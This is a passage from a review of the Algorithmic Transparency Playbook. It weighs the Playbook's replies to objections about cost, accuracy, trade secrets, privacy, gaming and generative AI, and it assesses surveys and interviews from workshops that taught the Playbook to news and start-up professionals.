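The Playbook answers six objections that an employee may hear from colleagues. On cost, Bell and colleagues reply that people often grossly overstate the expense and forget the cost of doing nothing. As evidence, they cite the $5 billion fine that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019. That case was about how the company handled users' personal data and what it told them about their control over it. It shows that privacy violations can be expensive, but it is weak evidence about the cost of explaining an algorithm, and the Playbook gives no figures for that.

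The reply on accuracy has much better evidence. The Playbook answers the claim that transparency makes algorithms less accurate with "This is not true", although the text below softens this to "not necessarily". A year earlier, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues had tested this by comparing three opaque and four interpretable types of model on two public datasets. One had 1,044 records of Portuguese pupils, and the task was to predict who would fail. The other had 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

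The best opaque model had an overall accuracy of 89% on both datasets, and the best interpretable one had 88%. A baseline that ignored the data got 77% and 75%, so there was little room for the models to differ. The researchers also measured what matters to an agency with limited staff, which is the share of cases ranked in the top quarter that are correct. For pupils, the best models of both kinds tied at 77%. For houses, the best opaque model got 85% and the best interpretable one 78%. In every 100 visits, a tax assessor using the opaque model would find about seven more of the expensive houses than one using the interpretable model.

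The study then tested whether people understood the models, with 168 participants who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one opaque and one interpretable model. For each model, they had to predict its output for a case and identify its most important factor, then rate how well they understood it. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between opaque and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing.

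This result is useful but limited. All the participants, including those with an opaque model, got an overview that showed how important each factor was. The opaque model in the survey was a random forest. Participants never saw XGBoost, which had the seven-point advantage on houses, so the study doesn't show that they understood the most accurate model. They also had nothing at stake, as the researchers acknowledge. The study does support the idea that people can cope with an opaque model if it comes with a good summary.

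Newer evidence from Denmark suggests the trade-off is small but real. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) predicted which university applicants would finish their degrees. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate. Random guessing scores 50%. Grade averages plus the choice of programme scored at most 64.6%. Logistic regression, a simple model with a readable formula, scored 68.5%. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, scored 69.6%.

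Most of the gain therefore came from the simple model. But Nielsen and colleagues estimate that if universities had to cut admissions by 10%, the transformer's extra 1.1 points would mean 136 more graduates and $31 million more in public revenue a year. They also think logistic regression could meet the EU's transparency rules, but doubt that a transformer could. A manager who hears "This is not true" from a colleague and then sees those figures will have good reason to feel misled. It would be safer to say that the loss is often small, and that someone should measure it before choosing a model.

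### Source code and trade secrets

Bell and colleagues reply that transparency doesn't require a company to publish its source code. Most people can't read code, and it may be useless without the data and infrastructure around it. This is the most convincing of the six replies. The EU's top court reasoned similarly in 2025 when it found that a formula alone would not explain a credit score to a customer. An outside expert may still need the code to check a system, and the Playbook allows for that.

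The Playbook acknowledges that transparency can conflict with protecting intellectual property. It suggests revealing only part of the system, such as three to five factors, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. The first suggestion is sensible, although *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, shows that explanations can make a model much easier to copy. In one of those studies, attackers used 1,000 queries, each returning a counterfactual explanation, to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. A business customer with open access to a scoring service might be able to do this, though an applicant with one rejection letter couldn't.

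Differential privacy is a poor fit for this problem. A training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

When ε is small, the trained model would be much the same without any one person's data. That protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which adding differential privacy to the counterfactuals made copying harder, so a vendor would need to protect the explanations as well as the training.

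### Privacy

The Playbook calls it "a complete myth" that transparency means sacrificing privacy, and says it is never necessary to expose sensitive data. Taken literally, this is right, because a company can explain a rejection without publishing anyone's records, but the explanation itself can reveal the data.

The clearest case is a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. If the factors are treated as independent, the SHAP share of factor *i* is

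$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where *w* is the weight, *x* is the applicant's value and *x̄* is the average value. Suppose the résumé screener takes off 2 points for each month out of work, and the average applicant has a gap of 3 months. If a letter shows −18 for this factor, anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out that the applicant was out of work for 12 months. She knows that already, of course. The risk is that someone else gets hold of the letter.

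With more complex models, attackers have to estimate the inputs. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), researchers did this on three leading commercial platforms. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attacker submits their own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then uses this to reconstruct the inputs behind another customer's report. That customer's data need not be in the training set, so differentially private training doesn't protect them. In another study in their review, researchers inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other factors were correlated with it.

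Explanations can also reveal whose data was used to train a model. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more of this leakage than earlier work had reported. Fairly simple fixes, such as adding noise and capping extreme values, reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The tests used image classifiers, so the figures may not hold for hiring records.

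The danger varies a lot. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, an attack based on counterfactuals worked to some extent on one credit dataset but was close to guessing in several tests on other datasets. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better explanations can leak more information, but Oksuz and colleagues found too many exceptions to call this a rule. An employer should at least treat explanation letters as personal data, and can probably leave out the exact SHAP values because few applicants would miss them.

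### Gaming

Some managers fear that applicants will exploit whatever they learn about a system. Bell and colleagues reply that people already do this without transparency, for instance by hiding keywords in white text on their résumés. They also argue that transparency increases trust, and that people who trust a system may be willing to discuss how to prevent abuse.

This is the weakest of the six replies, partly because even an applicant who trusts the screener completely still wants the job. The Playbook also cites only the 2022 study of pupils and houses for its "substantial data" on trust. That study used four measures, the two tasks and participants' ratings of their understanding and confusion, none of which measured trust. The study's survey of earlier research does mention that explanations can increase trust, but also that they can create false trust.

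Nielsen and colleagues take the problem more seriously, though they did not measure it. Their most accurate model used each student's ranked list of the programmes they had applied for. Danish admissions deliberately ignore this list because students would start changing it to get a better score. A designer can often avoid the problem by choosing factors that are hard to fake. For example, the warehouse company could tell applicants that a forklift licence counts, and anyone who then got one would not be cheating. If it told them instead that the word "forklift" counts, many would hide the word in their applications in white text.

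### Generative AI

The Playbook's features mostly assume a system with a fixed list of input factors. A screener built on a language model may have no such list, because it processes the whole résumé as text. The Playbook's advice on inventory, stakeholders, testing and maintenance still applies well to such a screener, but attribute importance and attribute influence, two of the three baseline features, do not. A developer can estimate how much individual words affected an output, but Smith and Luka state in their guide, published in May 2026 with funding from Google, that there are no reliable methods for explaining why a large language model produced a particular output.

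Smith and Luka recommend other features. They say users should be told that they are dealing with AI, what it is for, where its information came from and the confidence level of its output. They also recommend that organisations write a "system card", which is similar to the Playbook's label but longer, and also covers safeguards, known risks and ways to complain. Few people may read it, since only 32% of the end users in the Berkeley group's survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers had ever opened a model card, a similar document about the underlying model.

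Their guide handles the problem of defaults better than the Playbook does. Every system has to meet a minimum that includes disclosure, an evaluation plan and a route for raising problems, and riskier systems have to do more. Each system also has a named owner.

The substitutes are still weaker than what they replace. A citation identifies the source of a claim but doesn't explain why an applicant scored 42. Smith and Luka also list the model's written reasoning among the signals that help users decide whether to trust an output. This is hard to reconcile with their own statement about reliable explanations, because the reasoning is also an output of the same model.

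An employer could avoid some of this by using the language model only to extract named facts from each résumé, such as licences and years of experience, and scoring those facts with a simple points table. The model would still make mistakes, but an applicant could see the list of facts and point out, for example, that her forklift licence is missing.

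## What happened when professionals were taught the Playbook

Nearly all the evidence about the Playbook comes from teaching it. After a short course at CHI in April 2023, Bell and Stoyanovich turned the material into a two-hour workshop and ran it twice, once online for 15 people from the news media and once in person for 12 people who worked in or with start-ups. They wanted to know whether participants would understand algorithmic transparency better afterward, and whether they would push for it at work.

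Their two papers on the workshop overlap. *Making Transparency Influencers* (2024) describes the news session. *Making Transparency Advocates*, a 2024 preprint that became a paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, covers that same session and the start-up session. Anyone using both papers should count the journalists only once.

### From a conference course to a workshop

The CHI course lasted 75 minutes and assumed no prior knowledge. The course description, *The Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2023), names executives, managers and other practitioners as the audience, along with auditors and regulators. Technologists, who could act at the lowest cost according to the 2023 article, were a secondary audience.

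The instructors planned 45 minutes on the background, the common objections and the Playbook's four steps, then 10 minutes on a government agency's unemployment system as an example of good practice. The last 20 minutes were for a game in groups of five. Each player was randomly assigned a stakeholder, and the group used the checklist to make a hiring or healthcare system transparent in a way that would suit all the group's stakeholders.

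People who took the course asked the instructors for more depth on the basics and more about the available tools. Bell and Stoyanovich expanded the opening module and added a new one on tools. The news workshop then had five modules, and most of the remaining time went to surveys and discussion.

| Module | Minutes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| All About Transparency | 20 | Definitions, types of transparency, stakeholders and their goals |
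| Transparency Tools | 10 | Labels, model cards, measures of each factor's importance, dashboards |
| The Transparency Playbook | 15 | Disclosing the use of AI, and handling trade secrets and bought-in systems |
| Role play | 15 | Arguing for and against disclosure at a fictional news company |
| Becoming a Transparency Influencer | 10 | Common objections and how to answer them |

Bell taught the session on Zoom and took his examples from journalism, including CNET, a media company that had published AI-generated articles, many with errors. For the role play, participants split into four rooms and imagined that they managed a social news company with a new AI tool for moderating comments. Half argued for telling people about the tool, and the other half raised objections of the kind the Playbook answers. In one room, those for disclosure pointed to a reader who expected "to be talking to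 humans", while those against it said the extra work would take time away from improving the product.

The game at CHI had people design transparency for particular stakeholders, which is the core of the Playbook's method. The new exercise instead had the news professionals practise persuading managers, and they got the method mostly from a 15-minute talk. This suited the aim of producing advocates, but made the workshop a poor test of whether people can use the checklist.

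### The case for working from within

Bell and Stoyanovich based the workshop on organisational scholar Debra Meyerson's idea of "tempered radicals", committed employees who change an institution slowly from within, sometimes without telling anyone. Bell and Stoyanovich give the example of a Black senior executive at a large bank on the US West Coast who, over 30 years, hired an additional 3,500 women and members of minorities in a covert effort to make the company more diverse.

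They hypothesised that employees who understood algorithmic transparency could have a similar effect. They called these employees "transparency influencers" in 2024 and "transparency advocates" in 2025. They had some reason to expect teaching to help, because earlier studies in other fields had linked education to more socially minded behaviour. They also doubted that laws or corporate promises would be enough, and pointed out that Microsoft had laid off an AI ethics team in 2023.

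The bank is a slightly awkward precedent because its senior executive had three decades and could decide whom to hire, while a newsroom developer who wants readers to know about an algorithm usually has to convince somebody else. The Microsoft layoffs also show that advocates are at risk, not just corporate promises, because a company that can dismiss its ethics staff can dismiss an outspoken employee.

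The hypothesis holds only if participants learn something, act on it and get their organisations to change, and if those changes make systems easier to understand. The surveys and interviews cover what participants learned and a little of what they did with it.

### What the surveys show

Bell and Stoyanovich report 15 pairs of before-and-after surveys across the two workshops. Participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 5.00 to 7.79 out of 10. Their willingness to advocate for transparency at work rose from 4.14 to 4.71 out of 5.

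The participants were already keen when they arrived, so their average willingness score could have risen by at most 0.86 on the five-point scale. It rose by 0.57, which is most of what was possible but only about half a point.

Bell and Stoyanovich label these averages as coming from 15 people, but 15 whole-number answers can't average 7.79. The nearest possible averages are 7.73 and 7.80. Fourteen answers adding up to 109 would average 7.79, and the other three averages are also possible with 14 answers. Perhaps one person skipped these questions. If so, the willingness scores of the other 14 rose by a total of eight points.

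Could gains of this size be chance? The following calculation is this reference's own and uses the averages and standard deviations that Bell and Stoyanovich print. The usual test divides the average change by its standard error, which depends on how much the change varied from person to person. The printed figures don't reveal that variation, but they do limit it. The standard deviation of the changes can't be larger than the standard deviations before and after added together, so the lowest possible result is

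$$t_{\min}=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{after}}-\bar{x}_{\text{before}}}{(s_{\text{before}}+s_{\text{after}})/\sqrt{14}}$$

where *x̄* is the average score and *s* the standard deviation. With 14 people, *t* has to exceed 2.16 to pass the conventional 5% threshold.

For understanding, the lowest possible *t* is about 3.8, so the gain is statistically significant however the answers from before and after were paired. For willingness to advocate at work, the lowest possible *t* is about 1.7, so the published figures don't guarantee that the gain is significant. But a *t* that low is unlikely, because the people keenest beforehand would have to be the least keen afterwards, so the gain may well be real.

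The ratings went up by more than chance would explain, but people graded themselves, so the increase doesn't show that they knew more. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among the Portuguese job counsellors, for example. But three of the four news professionals whom Bell and Stoyanovich interviewed said the workshop had made them realise how much they didn't know. If they had overrated themselves at the start, the true gain would be larger than the measured one. A short quiz before and after the workshop would have helped to show whether people had learned more.

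Similar courses have produced similar results. *We Are AI* (2025) evaluated a public course that Stoyanovich co-designed. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, de Paula and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who attended their workshops at Meta felt they understood responsible AI better and were more motivated to apply it. These results make the Playbook workshop's gain more believable, but they suggest that much of it could come from any decent course on the subject.

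### What participants did next

Bell and Stoyanovich interviewed seven people, four of them from the news workshop. In the summary of the 2025 paper, they say four people took some action afterwards, but in the results they identify only three (P2, P3 and P4), all from the news workshop.

P2, a researcher with a doctorate in human-computer interaction and existing expertise in transparency, recommended the Playbook to colleagues but told the interviewers, "I always would've advocated for transparency anyway". P2's advocacy is therefore weak evidence that the workshop creates advocates. The workshop did give P2 better material, so it may make existing advocates more effective.

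P3, who managed a team of developers at an online media company, said the Playbook's breakdown of stakeholders "was put into use immediately". P3 also planned to check for model cards if the company ever bought a model.

P4, who worked in local television news, went furthest. During the workshop, P4 texted co-workers about disclosing how their company's AI moderation worked, and in the following days had about five conversations about AI transparency, compared with almost none before. P4 then attended an organisation-wide meeting on AI strategy and asked whether the company needed to disclose its use of AI. The room "got really quiet", and colleagues raised some objections that P4 had heard in the workshop. P4 still came away optimistic, saying that disclosure was "definitely on the agenda now".

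Bell and Stoyanovich use these accounts to distinguish three levels of advocacy: talking about transparency with colleagues, building it into one's own work, and trying to change the culture of the whole organisation. The distinction is useful because the levels require different amounts of power. P3 could change a small team's routine without asking anyone, which is close to what Meyerson described, while P4 needed a meeting full of people to agree.

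The levels describe what people attempted, and neither paper establishes what resulted. Bell and Stoyanovich don't report that P3's team used its list of stakeholders to build a feature, or that P4's company went on to disclose anything. They write that they hope to have made a medium-sized media company more responsible, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

The advocacy also concerned a fairly narrow kind of transparency. P4 wanted the company to tell people that it used AI, which is much less than explaining to a reader why the system removed her comment. P1, P3 and P4 thought even disclosure was unnecessary when AI had helped to write a headline, and P3 said that users "might not actually care". That may be reasonable, since a headline generator, unlike a system that moderates comments, makes no decisions about people and so falls outside the Playbook's main subject. Bell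 and Stoyanovich conclude that future courses should tie the need for transparency more closely to the degree of automation and the possible harm.

### Newsrooms and start-ups

Bell and Stoyanovich suggest that willingness to advocate depends on a person's field. The news professionals were generally receptive, and P1's newspaper had unanimously agreed to include the principle "transparency is key" in its AI code of conduct. People from the start-ups had less time for transparency.

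The contrast is plausible but rests on very few people, mainly P5 and P6 on the start-up side. The news group attended online and the start-up group in person, so the sessions differed in more than the participants' jobs. Newsrooms weren't all willing either. P4 described a "TV newsroom mindset" that was averse to disclosure, and one of P4's colleagues thought it was already too late to start.

Other research supports the finding about start-ups. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that start-ups have more trouble than large firms getting support for responsible AI work. But large firms have trouble too. In more than 120 of the studies, researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

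*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop in November 2025 at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. Management allowed only 90 minutes, the most it thought the company could spare. Eight staff placed 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act on a chart according to their likely impact and the effort involved.

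The staff cared about requirements that helped users or themselves. They were happy to log what the AI system did, because the logs would also help them trace errors that customers reported. They put formal technical documentation in the chart's "Money Pit" corner because they thought it mainly served auditors. One participant said that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that it competed with product improvements for time and resources.

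This is partly good for the Playbook's stakeholder-first approach, because a start-up developer may be more willing to build a transparency feature if she can see which user it helps. But a team that cares mainly about users may neglect compliance officers.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also followed the work further than the NYU researchers did. The company turned the workshop's ideas into tasks in its ordinary project-management system, and the paper tracks three of them. In one, the developers installed a logging tool. In another, an audit found that the product already told users when they were dealing with AI. The study covers only one company, which was studied by its own governance officer and whose products weren't high-risk under the Act. But it shows that researchers can track a workshop's effects on a product, even in a very small firm.

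### Who came, who left and who was asking

Participants chose to attend the Playbook workshops, and their high willingness scores at the start suggest that many needed little convincing. Fifteen people started the online session and seven stayed to the end. Most of the others left when the role play began, 45 minutes in, and so missed the module on becoming an advocate. Bell and Stoyanovich suspect that those who left had already got enough from the lectures, and they acknowledge that the feedback from those who stayed was probably too positive. Some may instead have left because they didn't want to role-play with strangers on Zoom. P3 found the exercise awkward, but P4 liked it because the scenario closely matched a real system at work.

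The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much participants would have talked about AI transparency without the course. They might have talked about it quite a lot, because newsrooms were arguing about ChatGPT in 2023, and P1 and P4 worked for organisations that had recently held their own meetings on AI. The follow-up came within days or weeks, far too soon to see whether participants were acting as tempered radicals. Bell and Stoyanovich were also assessing their own course, and people may have been reluctant to tell a teacher that it had made no difference. The researchers took notes on the news interviews instead of recording them, so that participants could speak freely about their employers.

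Such weaknesses are common in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed, and call for research that follows people and teams over longer periods.

A better-controlled study suggests why the choice of participants matters. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, wanted people who were not already committed to responsible AI, so they advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models in general and screened out volunteers with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 practitioners looked for possible harms in their own projects, first without help and then after reading AI-generated stories about things going wrong. Some read generic stories, while others read vivid ones written to surprise them, such as one about a maintenance algorithm that neglected the lift a disabled employee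 depended on.

Readers of the vivid stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second task, compared with 8.3 minutes for readers of the generic ones, and found more new types of harm. The five participants already committed to responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories generally described specific changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data, while the three who had read generic ones mostly had little to report. Nine replies are too few to prove much, but the study had a comparison group and a longer follow-up, both of which the Playbook research lacks.

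Attracting enthusiasts may suit a course meant to train advocates, since an organisation may need only a few. But those advocates have to persuade colleagues who would never sign up, and 15 minutes of role play with other volunteers is little preparation for that. Nahar and colleagues spent time in a company and found that data scientists largely ignored the templates and training its governance team had produced. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to.

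The advocate's job may also be changing. Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 more often describe formal responsible-AI roles and procedures, while earlier ones described individuals acting on their own initiative. An employee at a large company may now have a specialist to consult, which could make her advocacy more effective or less necessary, but an employee at a start-up may still have to act alone.

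Bell and Stoyanovich tested teaching and advocacy, not whether any participant's system became easier to understand or came closer to complying with a law. They didn't ask readers whether they could make sense of a moderation decision, or regulators whether a disclosure was adequate. There appears to be no later evaluation of the Playbook, and no published account of an organisation independent of its creators using it from inventory to maintenance. The home page of the free online course, NYU Center for Responsible AI's *The Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (2023), has carried a notice that the course is still under construction.
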